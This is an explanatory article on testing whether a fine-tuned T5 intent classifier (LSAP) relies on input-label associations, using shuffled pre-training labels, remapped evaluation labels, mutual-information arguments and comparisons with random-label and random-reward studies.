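# Shuffled Pre-training Labels and Remapped Evaluation Labels: Testing Whether a Fine-tuned Language Model Relies on Input-Label Associations

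## The question and the model it was first asked about

Text classification sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes. One common form, intent classification, sorts requests by what the person wants. For example, a travel assistant should classify "Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore" as "Book flight". Many classifiers built on language models write out the name of the class. They can learn a new task from very few examples if they have first trained on a large, mixed collection of requests labeled with class names. In *Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, Mueller, Krone and colleagues (2022) gave a model this extra training, then a single example of each class in Snips, a standard set of voice-assistant requests. Its accuracy was 88.7 percent, compared with 71.1 percent without the extra training.

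That gain has more than one possible cause. The model may have learned which names go with which requests, so that it answers a request for a flight with a name containing "flight". Seeing more than a million class names may also have helped regardless of how they were paired with requests, perhaps by getting the model used to writing short phrases of a verb and a noun. The accuracy figure is consistent with either explanation. To tell them apart, Mueller and colleagues shuffled the labels among the pre-training examples and renamed the classes in the evaluation data.

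Earlier experiments give the second story some support. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, trained models on documents made of random three-letter nonsense words and then taught them to summarize real text. The nonsense pre-training gave an average of 95 percent of the improvement that ordinary pre-training gives over a random start on two of four benchmarks, and 37 percent on the other two. In one of the pre-training tasks, the model had to continue a document whose second half was unrelated to the first, so it could not learn which output went with which input. This task still raised a word-overlap score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7, but barely helped with news summaries. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that image networks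 pre-trained on random labels learned later tasks faster than networks trained from scratch. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reported that abstract, algorithmically generated data gave benefits that persisted after fine-tuning. The 2020 and 2021 papers, however, compared against untrained networks. A language model that has already read a great deal of text has less to gain from a generic warm-up, so these results make the second story possible for Mueller's model without making it likely.

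### Numbered classes and named classes

The older kind of classifier does not use class names. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) describes the standard design, in which an encoder turns the input text into a vector *h*, and a matrix *W* with one row per class turns that vector into scores. The predicted probabilities are softmax(*Wh*), where softmax rescales the scores to be positive and sum to one. The class "Book flight" might be row 4 of *W*, and renaming it would not change any of the numbers.

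T5, the main model in the 2022 experiment, classifies text by writing the label itself. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) cast every language task as text in, text out, so the model can write a label that is not on the list of classes. Raffel and colleagues counted any such answer as wrong, giving "hamburger" as an example, but never saw one. With one training example per class, however, Mueller and colleagues found that plain T5 answered "RateMusic", a blend of the real Snips classes PlayMusic and RateBook.

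In exchange for that risk, the model can use label semantics, the meaning of the words in a class name. T5 has seen "book" and "flight" many times before it is given a travel request, and it can apply what it has learned about those words to both the input and the label. The drawback is that the wording of the labels matters. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) points out that a growing class of systems lets the caller supply the class names at request time, and accuracy then depends on the names the caller chooses.

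### Stages of training

T5 acquires its knowledge of words in pre-training, a long first stage of training on unlabeled text, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web pages. In the training task, called span denoising, a program removes 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from a passage and marks the gaps, and the model fills them in. For example, the program might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week".

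Fine-tuning comes last and uses labeled examples of the target task. In k-shot fine-tuning, the model gets at most k examples of each class. Snips has seven classes, so a 1-shot model learns the task from seven sentences, and most of what it does well must come from earlier training.

Mueller and colleagues inserted a third stage between these two, called secondary pre-training, which used data broader than the target task but closer to it than web pages are. Such stages have since become routine and acquired other names. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) call an intermediate stage midtraining when its data includes some general text, and continued pretraining when it includes none. Mueller and colleagues' 2022 method is continued pretraining by that definition.

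### Label Semantic Aware Pre-training

The method's full name is Label Semantic Aware Pre-training, or LSAP. Its secondary pre-training data consists of 1,366,818 utterances, each with an intent label in plain words, and the labels are of very uneven quality:

- **Human-labeled:** 129,936 examples, of which 119,920 come from unpublished benchmark datasets and 10,016 are online banking queries.
- **Heuristically labeled:** 110,573 examples from the how-to site WikiHow. The label is an article's title without "How to", and the utterance is the longest step in the article.
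- **Machine-labeled:** 446,309 customer-support tweets and 680,000 Reddit comments, together 82 percent of the total.

For the machine-labeled part, one model first classified utterances as expressing a goal, and a copy of T5 fine-tuned on the better-labeled data then wrote a label for each. When people checked samples of 150 utterances, 91 percent of the selected tweets expressed a goal, compared with 76 percent of the selected Reddit comments after the researchers had discarded the less confident half. Nearly a quarter of the remaining Reddit comments therefore probably have an intent label but no clear intent, which makes the pairing noisy even before shuffling.

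The labeler also tended to reuse words from the utterance, labeling "i'm wondering if there's fireworks for sale there?" as "Fireworks for sale". A model trained on such pairs can learn a fairly general rule, to choose the label whose words fit the request, and it would need some such rule to do well on new classes. Only 682 pre-training examples had a label containing the name of a class in Snips or in ATIS, a second evaluation dataset. That is about 0.05 percent of the data (the paper prints 0.005 percent, which looks like a slip), so memorizing the evaluation labels can hardly explain the gain.

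Mueller and colleagues tried three ways of presenting an utterance and its label to T5. The table shows each one for the flight request, where "(gap)" represents the marker for missing text. The last row is a control without labels.

| Pre-training format | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Span denoising | Find me a flight from (gap) to Baltimore. Book flight | NYC |
| Intent classification | intent classification: Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. | Book flight |
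| Label denoising | Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. (gap) | Book flight |
| Utterance-only control | Find me a (gap) from NYC to Baltimore. | flight |

Span denoising masks random parts of the joined text, so the label often stays visible and the model predicts other words instead. Intent classification and label denoising both make the model produce the whole label every time. They differ only in format, since intent classification marks the task with a prefix and label denoising puts a gap marker after the utterance. In 1-shot accuracy on Snips, label denoising reached 88.7 percent and intent classification 67.1 percent. The second figure is lower than plain T5's 71.1 percent, even though all the T5 models were later fine-tuned in the intent classification format. Perhaps the gap marker helps because it resembles T5's original training, but Mueller and colleagues did not test that.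 The same million pairs can help or hurt depending on their format, which is one more reason not to treat a gain as proof that the model learned the pairs. From here on, LSAP means the label denoising version unless stated otherwise.

### Baselines and evaluation datasets

Two baselines help narrow down the source of the gain. Plain T5 goes straight from its original pre-training to fine-tuning, so the difference between it and LSAP measures the full effect of the secondary stage. The utterance-only control, named "T5 (adapted)" in the paper, has a secondary stage on the same utterances with the labels removed. Its lead over plain T5 measures domain adaptation, the benefit of training on more text of a relevant kind.

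The comparison uses four intent datasets. Snips has seven equally common classes, each from a different domain. ATIS covers only air travel and has 20 classes of very unequal size, some of which occur once or never in the training data. A request with two intents in ATIS gets one label that joins their names, such as "book flight # airfare". The other two datasets are the reminder and weather portions of TOPv2, with nine and four classes. Both are small, and the weather test set has 148 requests, so one answer changes the score by about 0.7 points. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs of 1-shot fine-tuning.

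| Dataset | Classes | Plain T5 | Utterance-only control | LSAP, span denoising | LSAP, label denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | 7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 80.9 | 88.7 |
| ATIS | 20 | 45.8 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| TOPv2 reminder | 9 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| TOPv2 weather | 4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 61.5 | 72.7 |

On Snips, the control gains only 3.8 points over plain T5, while LSAP scores another 13.8 points higher. Mueller and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement may come from label semantics and only a small part from domain adaptation. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the control trained with span denoising and LSAP with label denoising. A fairer comparison is with the span denoising version of LSAP, which scores 80.9 percent. Adding labels without changing the format therefore raises the score by 6.0 points, and changing the format as well raises it by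 the other 7.8. The control can't use label denoising because it has no labels to hide.

On ATIS, by contrast, the control, which uses no labels, gains 21.1 of the 22.9 points that separate plain T5 from LSAP. Adding labels in the same format gives 0.1 points. The ATIS averages also vary widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points for plain T5 and 14.3 for LSAP, so the remaining 1.8-point difference deserves little weight. Snips and the two TOPv2 sets are better places to look for any special effect of labels in secondary pre-training.

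These accuracies are no longer impressive. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) gave 41 small open models a list of the Snips classes and no training examples. Thirty-two of the models scored above 80 percent and the best reached 99.8, and the researchers recommend giving Snips less weight in future comparisons. The 2022 figures are still of interest for the differences between conditions that share a model and a set of utterances.

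### Association and independent information

Even a perfectly matched control would not resolve the original question, because adding labels to the data introduces both the label names and their pairing with utterances. To separate the two, we can write the pre-training data as pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an utterance and *y* is its label. The data then has a distribution of utterances *p*(*x*), a distribution of labels *p*(*y*), and a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) that describes which utterances and labels occur together.

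An input-label association is a learned link between a kind of input and a particular label name, such as the link between requests for flights and "Book flight". The model can learn it only from the joint distribution. Independent information is whatever the model gains from label names regardless of which input each name accompanied. The model would still gain it if every label were drawn at random from *p*(*y*). Examples would be knowing what intent names tend to look like and the habit of filling a gap at the end of a request with a short phrase.

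LSAP also improved topic classification, for example from 41.9 to 49.2 percent on 1-shot Yahoo! Answers, although topic names such as "Health" were not labels in its pre-training data. Mueller and colleagues took this as evidence that LSAP teaches T5 "how to be a better text classifier in general". The improvement could come from independent information, but it could just as well come from a general form of association, a tendency to choose the label name whose words suit the text, which would carry over from intents to topics.

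The two accounts predict different results for each corruption. Shuffling the pre-training labels preserves *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) but not the joint distribution. If LSAP's advantage comes entirely from independent information, the shuffled version should still score about 88.7 percent on 1-shot Snips. If it comes entirely from the association between inputs and labels, the score should fall to near the utterance-only control's 74.9 percent.

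Renaming the evaluation classes does not change pre-training. Each class takes another's name throughout the training and test sets, so every "Book flight" might become "Airfare". The groups of requests and the list of names stay the same, so a model that relies on independent information should remain as accurate as before. A model that relies on association has already learned to link some requests to "Book flight", but its few training examples now link them to "Airfare". Its accuracy should therefore fall, and fall most when it has the fewest examples. The model may have learned the old link at any earlier stage, including T5's original pre-training, so the renaming can also be tested on plain T5. The shuffle applies only to a model that had labels in its secondary stage.

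If both causes contributed, the results would fall somewhere in between. On 1-shot Snips, however, shuffling the labels lowered LSAP's score by 42.4 points, far more than the 17.6 points the whole secondary stage had added.

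## Shuffling the labels in the pre-training data

A drop that large leaves LSAP well below plain T5, so training on shuffled labels probably did some harm itself.

### Running the shuffle

The corruption takes four steps:

1. Finish all the collecting, filtering and machine labeling, and save the result as a table with a column of utterances and a column of labels. The order matters for LSAP, because its labeler learned from the better-labeled data. Shuffling that data first would have changed the wording of the machine-written labels as well as their places.
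2. Draw one random permutation of the rows and reorder the label column by it, leaving the utterances where they are.
3. Check that every label has the same count as before, that no utterance has changed, and that about as many rows kept their label as chance predicts.
4. Go back to the original T5 and repeat the secondary pre-training with the same format and settings.

Mueller and colleagues used label denoising for the last step. They found that three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or about 32,000 updates, generally worked best. Fine-tuning and testing then use the correct class names, so any change in accuracy comes from the pre-training.

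Here is the shuffle on a made-up dataset of six rows.

| Row | Utterance | Original label | Shuffled label | Taken from row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. | Book flight | Play music | 3 |
| 2 | I need to fly to Denver on Friday. | Book flight | Book flight | 1 |
| 3 | Put on some jazz. | Play music | Set alarm | 6 |
| 4 | Play something with a saxophone. | Play music | Book flight | 2 |
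| 5 | Will it rain tomorrow? | Get weather | Play music | 4 |
| 6 | Wake me at seven. | Set alarm | Get weather | 5 |

The shuffle preserves the utterances, the label strings and the label counts, so there are still two copies of "Book flight" and one of "Set alarm". It destroys the mutual information between input and label, which measures how much reading the input reduces uncertainty about the label. In the original table, someone who knows only the label counts has 1.92 bits of uncertainty about the label, and reading the utterance removes all of it. After a random shuffle, reading a new utterance removes none.

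The mutual information is zero only for the process that assigns the labels. In the finished table, each utterance still has one fixed label, so a model could memorize all six rows, but this would not help it label a seventh request.

### Labels that survive by chance

Row 2 kept its label even though every label moved, because it received the "Book flight" from row 1. The expected share of such rows follows from the label counts. Suppose a label *y* appears on a fraction *p*(*y*) of the rows. A random permutation is equally likely to give a row any entry in the label column, so a row that starts with *y* ends with *y* with probability *p*(*y*). Since a fraction *p*(*y*) of the rows start with *y*, that label contributes *p*(*y*) × *p*(*y*), and the total over all labels is

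expected share kept = Σ *p*(*y*)²

For the six rows, this is 10/36, or between one and two rows. It is one half for two equally common classes and one seventh for seven.

LSAP's label set is so large that shuffling leaves almost no examples with their original label. Its five sources list 455,517 intents in total, if no two sources share any. If the labels within each source were equally common, about 13 of the 1,366,818 examples would keep their label. Real labels are less evenly distributed, so the true number is higher, but even a label covering one percent of the corpus would add only 0.01 percentage points to the share of examples that keep their label.

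Shuffling the labels in a two-class dataset leaves half of them correct, but guessing would also get half right, so no association remains between inputs and labels. Forcing every label to change would be a mistake, because it would swap the positives and negatives and leave the new labels as informative as the old ones. The formula is useful for checking that the shuffle worked, but it doesn't measure how much information remains.

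### Shuffling within a source

Mueller and colleagues describe shuffling the intents across all the pre-training data, regardless of source, so a banking query could be labeled with the title of a WikiHow article. The alternative is to shuffle within each source or domain, so that banking queries receive only labels from other banking queries.

This leaves a coarse association in place. A model trained on the result can still learn that requests about cards and transfers go with labels about cards and transfers, though not which request goes with which label. If *D* is the domain, and the text of an utterance *X* is enough to identify it, the mutual information with the label *Y* splits into two parts:

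I(*X*; *Y*) = I(*D*; *Y*) + I(*X*; *Y* | *D*)

I(*D*; *Y*) is the information about the label that comes from the domain alone, and I(*X*; *Y* | *D*) is the information that the rest of the utterance adds. Shuffling labels across the whole corpus removes both terms, while shuffling them within each domain removes only I(*X*; *Y* | *D*).

The choice between the two kinds of shuffle would probably matter most on Snips, which covers several domains. A model that had learned only to match music requests with music labels could do well there, but that kind of matching would help much less on ATIS, which covers a single domain. Comparing both shuffles on both datasets would show whether LSAP's advantage depends on recognizing the topic or on finer distinctions.

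However, LSAP's sources are a poor substitute for domains. The unpublished benchmark data covers more than 15 domains, and the tweets and Reddit comments have no domain labels, so someone would first have to sort them by topic. Shuffling within a small group also leaves a larger share of labels unchanged by chance. The banking data has 77 intents, so a shuffle within it would leave at least 1 in 77 labels unchanged, or about 130 of its 10,016 examples, compared with about one when the whole corpus is shuffled. Every WikiHow label is unique, so a shuffle within that source would leave one label in place on average.

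### What a model learns from shuffled labels

A model trained on shuffled labels can still learn how often each label occurs. The training loss for one example is −log *q*(*y* | *x*), where *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to label *y* after reading utterance *x*. When labels have no connection to utterances, the average loss is lowest if *q*(*y* | *x*) equals *p*(*y*), the proportion of examples with label *y*, for every utterance. For the six-row dataset, the best prediction for every utterance is one third "Book flight", one third "Play music", and one sixth for each of the other two labels.

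Any effect of the utterance on that prediction makes it worse on average, so training tends to weaken the connections that carry information from the utterance to the label, which is nearly the opposite of what classification needs. After 32,000 updates of learning to disregard the utterance, the model has to learn Snips from seven sentences. If Mueller and colleagues' usual number of passes applies, 1-shot fine-tuning on Snips consists of about 450 updates, each on a single sentence.

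Label denoising makes this worse. With span denoising, the model could still learn from predicting hidden words in the utterance when the label is wrong. Label denoising with shuffled labels never trains the model to predict those words, so the model may also miss some of the domain adaptation that the utterance-only control receives.

The model could also lower the loss by memorizing the pairs. To do this, it would have to use details of the input that are unrelated to the label's meaning. For example, it might learn that a sentence with both "NYC" and "Baltimore" goes with "Play music". Three passes through more than a million pairs give limited opportunity for this, though a large network might memorize some of them. A model that ignores the input can't get its average training loss below the entropy of the label distribution, which is 1.92 bits in the six-row example. A loss clearly below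 the entropy would therefore mean that the model had memorized some of the pairs.

### Random labels on images

Both the benefit and the damage are easier to see in image networks. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They then fine-tuned it on 25,000 other pictures with either real or random labels and compared it with a network trained from scratch. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can by itself speed up later learning, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before fine-tuning. In some setups, the pre-trained network still learned faster.

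The benefit came largely from the early layers. During training on random labels, the weights in the first layer came to line up with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. This alignment depends on the images, not their labels. To test this explanation, the researchers computed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without training on any labels. After 100 updates on the real task, a network with these weights classified 40 percent of test images correctly, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary random start. After 1,000 updates, the figures were 56 and 53 percent. The computed weights worked about as well as the three layers from a network trained on random labels.

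The later layers could cancel this benefit. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, pre-training slowed later learning. Many neurons in the later layers had become so specialized in the random task that they stopped responding as soon as the network switched to new images, which left it with less usable capacity. Making the network wider reduced the problem. Even when pre-training sped up learning, final accuracy on real labels was lower than without it.

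T5 probably has little more of this benefit to gain after its original pre-training, but its later layers can still specialize in a useless task. The image results are therefore consistent with training on shuffled labels making a language model worse than it was before, although Maennel and colleagues did not test a language model.

### Mislabeled reviews

Some recent experiments on language models seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on Amazon product reviews rated from one to five stars. They trained one version on the correct ratings and another on deliberately wrong ones, then tested both on other tasks: product reviews from the shop Flipkart, film reviews from IMDB, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes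 the untuned model and the Amazon model from the paper's main experiment for comparison.

| Fine-tuning data | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55 | 51.45 | 9.78 |
| Amazon, correct labels | 15.85 | 48.65 | 3.34 |
| Amazon, wrong labels | 16.75 | 48.80 | 4.02 |
| Amazon, main experiment | 39.95 | 69.05 | 12.97 |

The model trained on wrong labels did slightly better on all three tasks than the one trained on correct labels, and the researchers suggested that models can pick up structure in data even when labels are noisy. But both did worse than the model with no fine-tuning, so training on correct labels had given no benefit for the wrong labels to remove. On IMDB, which has two equally common classes, both also scored close to chance.

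The comparison is weak evidence that models can do without correct input-label pairs. The paper doesn't explain why its two models trained on correct Amazon ratings differ by 24 points on Flipkart and 20 on IMDB. It also doesn't describe how the researchers chose the wrong labels. If they consistently swapped one star with five, the labels would still carry all their information, but a random shuffle would remove it. The comparison also omits Amazon reviews, where wrong labels would be most likely to hurt.

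In the same paper, when the researchers raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to half, accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.15 to 57.80 percent, and the model called film reviews negative more often. A model can evidently carry class frequencies from one task to another. A shuffle that changed the label counts would mix this effect with the effect of breaking the link between inputs and labels, which is a good reason to permute the existing labels instead of drawing new ones at random.

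### Random rewards

The best-known case of harmless corruption comes from reinforcement learning. Usually, in math training, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them and rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the check with a coin toss. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in math, rose by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

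The coin toss could not have taught the model which answers were right, so the gain had to come from something it could already do. Shao and colleagues pointed to its tendency to reason in Python code without being able to run it. Before the extra training, 60.9 percent of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. The share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training, even with spurious rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which had different tendencies, mostly gained nothing or got worse.

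In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, a cap on how far a single update can raise the probability of a word. The cap is proportional to the word's current probability, so the probability of likely words can rise more than that of unlikely ones. The revised abstract also states that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attributed the effect to the training algorithm. They found that accuracy stayed flat under random rewards with simpler algorithms, while the popular methods PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it.

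Others have disputed both the mechanism and the gain:

- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8 percent. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain disappeared when they measured the starting model without its chat template, the fixed layout for conversations, which had been lowering its score.
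- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, turned clipping off and often still saw improvement. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of words in their Qwen runs, too few in their analysis to drive the gains. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved, so they concluded that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong and open to accidental reward. Their Llama model had links to contaminated data as well, however, so it doesn't rule out memorization.
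- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic problems, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models themselves.

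*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviewed the clipping, contamination and model-strength explanations and considered the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. The results of Mao and colleagues make it hard to argue that contaminated benchmarks always explain the gains. They also support the more general idea that noisy training can bring out an ability the model already has. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoint on problems made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, but without the instruction no run got above 23 percent.

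This doesn't imply that shuffled labels are harmless, because random rewards and random labels affect training differently. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for its group. Chen and colleagues showed that with coin-toss rewards the result is symmetric around zero, so training is as likely to make a given answer less probable as more probable. These updates tend to cancel out, apart from chance and any bias in the algorithm. Training on a shuffled label always makes that label more probable, and the label is usually wrong. Over many examples, the model learns to predict the label frequencies regardless of the input. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the answers itself, so an accidental reward reinforces an answer it was already likely to give.

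### Other controls

The shuffle both removes the association and trains the model to ignore what it reads, so it helps to compare it with milder controls. Of these, Mueller and colleagues ran only the utterance-only control alongside the shuffle. The table shows how the flight request would look in each control.

| Control | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. (gap) | Play music |
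| Utterances only | Find me a (gap) from NYC to Baltimore. | flight |
| Labels only | (gap) | Book flight |
| Partial shuffle | Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. (gap) | Book flight, or a random label in a chosen share of rows |
| Nonsense names | Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore. (gap) | dax wug |

Training on utterances alone isolates the effect of domain adaptation, and training on labels alone isolates the effect of information the labels carry independently of the utterances. The labels-only model sees every label name as often as LSAP does and learns to fill a gap with one, but it has no utterance to learn to ignore. If it beat plain T5 while the shuffled model did worse than plain T5, the mismatched pairs would be the likely cause of the shuffled model's lower performance. Mixing separate utterance-only and label-only examples in one dataset would give the model both kinds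 of text without pairing them.

A partial shuffle permutes the labels of a random fraction *f* of the rows, which lets researchers vary the amount of shuffling. If each utterance has one correct label *y*, the best prediction gives that label a probability of (1 − *f*) + *f* × *p*(*y*), and gives any other label *f* times its frequency. With 90 percent of the rows shuffled, the correct label still has a probability of at least 10 percent, which is higher than that of any other label unless one covers more than a ninth of the corpus. Using the utterance therefore improves prediction at almost any level short of a full shuffle. A steady fall in accuracy as *f* rises would suggest that the association weakens gradually, while a sudden fall near 100 percent would suggest that the model has stopped using the input.

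LSAP may be able to tolerate quite a lot of noise in its training data. The Reddit comments are its least reliable source, yet adding them to the other data raised 1-shot accuracy on Snips from 82.9 to 88.7 percent. But the comments also added 680,000 examples, so this comparison can't replace a partial shuffle, which would keep the amount of data fixed.

The nonsense-names control replaces each distinct label with its own meaningless string, so that "Book flight" becomes "dax wug" everywhere in the pre-training data. Because the replacement is one-to-one, it preserves the mutual information and removes only label semantics, including any words that the label shares with the request. It is a severe test for LSAP, whose labels occur about three times each on average, and only once each in the WikiHow data. A model can work out from a single example why a request for fireworks has the label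 "Fireworks for sale", but it could only memorize a nonsense name. A gentler version would replace each word consistently, turning "Book flight" into "dax wug" and "Book hotel" into "dax fep", so that the model could still learn what related labels have in common. If LSAP kept its advantage with such names, the consistent pairing would be enough to explain it without the familiar meanings of the words.

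## Remapping the labels in the evaluation data

Giving the evaluation classes each other's names is much cheaper than shuffling the pre-training labels, because it only requires another round of fine-tuning.

### The procedure

1. List every class name in the evaluation dataset, including any that occur only in the test set.
2. Draw a derangement of the list, a one-to-one reassignment in which no name keeps its own place. An easy way is to shuffle the list and start again if any name lands where it began.
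3. Rename every example in the training, development and test sets, leaving the utterances as they are.
4. Go back to the same pre-trained model and fine-tune it afresh on the renamed training set.
5. Score the answers on the test set against the new names.

Here is one derangement of the four intents from the shuffling example.

| Original name | New name |
|---|---|
| Book flight | Get weather |
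| Play music | Set alarm |
| Get weather | Play music |
| Set alarm | Book flight |

Every flight request the model trains on now has the output "Get weather", including "Find me a flight from NYC to Baltimore." In the test set, "Get weather" is also the right answer to "I need to fly to Denver on Friday.", and "Book flight" is wrong.

The renaming has to happen in one pass, with a lookup table from old names to new ones. If find-and-replace commands ran one after another, the first would change "Book flight" to "Get weather", and the second would change both the original and the new "Get weather" labels to "Play music", merging the two classes. The lookup also has to match whole labels, because in ATIS "airfare" is both a label and part of another label, "book flight # airfare".

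Checking that the old and new lists contain the same label names can catch mistakes in the remapping. *Label Semantics for Few Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Ma, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on a model that finds the names of people, places and organizations in text. The paper's printed example gives two new label names to the class for people and none to the class for places. This is probably a typing error, but the same error in code would change the task.

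It is easy to forget to rename the labels in the development set. Researchers often use this set to choose which version of the model to keep, and if it still had the old label names, they would tend to choose the version that had learned the least from the renamed data.

### Why an indifferent learner would score the same

Renaming the labels doesn't change which requests are grouped together, so a learner that treats label names as arbitrary symbols faces the same task with different symbols.

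To make this exact, let *S* be the training set, σ the renaming and σ(*S*) the training set with new names. Let *f*(*x*; *S*) be the model's answer to request *x* after fine-tuning on *S*. The learner is indifferent to names if, for every renaming and every request,

*f*(*x*; σ(*S*)) = σ(*f*(*x*; *S*))

Renaming the training labels only renames the model's answers. If the original label of a request *x* is *y*, its new label is σ(*y*), so the renamed model is right when σ(*f*(*x*; *S*)) = σ(*y*). Because σ gives each class a different name, this happens exactly when *f*(*x*; *S*) = *y*. The two models are therefore right about the same requests and have the same accuracy. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of examples, so in practice the equality applies to averages over many runs.

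*EquiTabPFN* (Arbel, Salinas and Hutter, 2025) calls this property target permutation equivariance and builds it into a classifier for tables of data. *TiCT* (2025) proves that a classifier for time series has the property if its encoder has learned to treat labels as abstract symbols. This classifier scores each class by adding up the similarities between a new series and the labeled examples of that class, and those similarities don't depend on what the class is called.

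Before fine-tuning, T5 already assigns each name a probability for each request. For a flight request, it might give "Book flight" a probability of 0.9 and "Get weather" 0.01. With the original names, fine-tuning needs to change little. If the renaming makes "Get weather" the correct name for flight requests, fine-tuning has to overcome odds of 90 to 1 before the two names are equally likely, so the drop should be largest with few examples.

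A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model was sensitive to the names before fine-tuning. An input-label association is the most likely reason, but not the only possible one. Arbel and colleagues tested TabPFN, an earlier model for tables that represents classes by number. They gave it nine training points, each in its own class, and numbered the classes in three different ways. The predicted regions changed each time, even though the class numbers had no meaning that the model could associate with the points. But there is no reason to expect this kind of sensitivity to favor the original names, so over many datasets it should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it.

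A model can also overuse a label name regardless of the request. Mueller and colleagues found that plain T5 answered "SearchCreativeWork" to requests from several Snips classes, even after training on equal numbers of examples from each class. Because the Snips classes are equally common in the test set too, moving an overused name from one class to another should have little effect on overall accuracy, though it could have a large effect in a dataset with very unequal classes.

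ATIS causes two further problems. First, some of its classes have no training examples. With the original names, a model might still label requests in these classes correctly from the meaning of the words, but after the renaming it has no way to learn the new names. More examples of the other classes would not remove this part of the drop. Second, ATIS class names share words, and similar requests often have similar names. Even a learner that knew no English could use this pattern, and a random renaming usually breaks it, so some of the drop on ATIS could come from a regularity within the dataset instead of from earlier training.

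### Keeping the comparison fair

The argument assumes that only the pairing of names and classes changes. Among other things, both versions should use the same fine-tuning sentences, so it is best to choose the sentences first and rename their labels afterwards.

**Name length.** A derangement keeps the same set of names, but it can replace a class's short name with a long one. T5 generates a name token by token, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If it gets each token right 98 percent of the time, it gets 98 percent of one-token names right but only about 90 percent of five-token names. The effect on overall accuracy mostly averages out when classes are equally common.

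Label names from outside the original list need more care because invented words usually split into more tokens than familiar ones. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) used six pairs of label words with Llama 3.1 8B and verified that each word, with its leading space, was a single token. Capitalization can also matter. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports that, for the same example, GPT-3 often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "No" a higher probability than "Yes".

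Mueller and colleagues used a prompt that contains only the task prefix, without class names. If a prompt explains what each class name means, the explanations have to change too, and the model then learns about the renaming from both the prompt and the examples.

Mueller and colleagues usually made two passes through the largest few-shot training set and doubled the number of passes each time the set halved. The original and renamed versions should follow the same schedule, but if the model does worse with the renamed labels, it may only have needed more time to learn them. Training both versions for longer would show whether the gap closes.

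With exact-match scoring, an answer is right only if it is identical to the new name. Other studies compare only the probabilities of the allowed names. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, "yes" counts as correct if it is more probable than "no", even if a third word is more probable than both. *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) likewise keeps only the scores of the class tokens. Because these methods rule out answers outside the list, their accuracy drops are not directly comparable with those under exact match.

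Excluding unrecognized answers when calculating accuracy can hide many failures. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) excludes them. This gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 92.4 percent accuracy on IMDB film reviews without any examples, but 12.2 percent of its answers matched no label. Counting those as wrong would lower accuracy to about 81 percent. If renaming the labels makes a model produce more unrecognized answers, excluding them will make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is.

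### How many renamings to draw

The number of derangements of *n* names is

*D*ₙ = *n*! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/*n*!)

For four names, this is 24 × (1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24) = 9. The sum quickly approaches 1/*e*, so about 37 percent of random shuffles are derangements, and finding one takes fewer than three attempts on average.

| Dataset | Classes | Possible derangements |
|---|---|---|
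| Any two-class dataset | 2 | 1 |
| TOPv2 weather | 4 | 9 |
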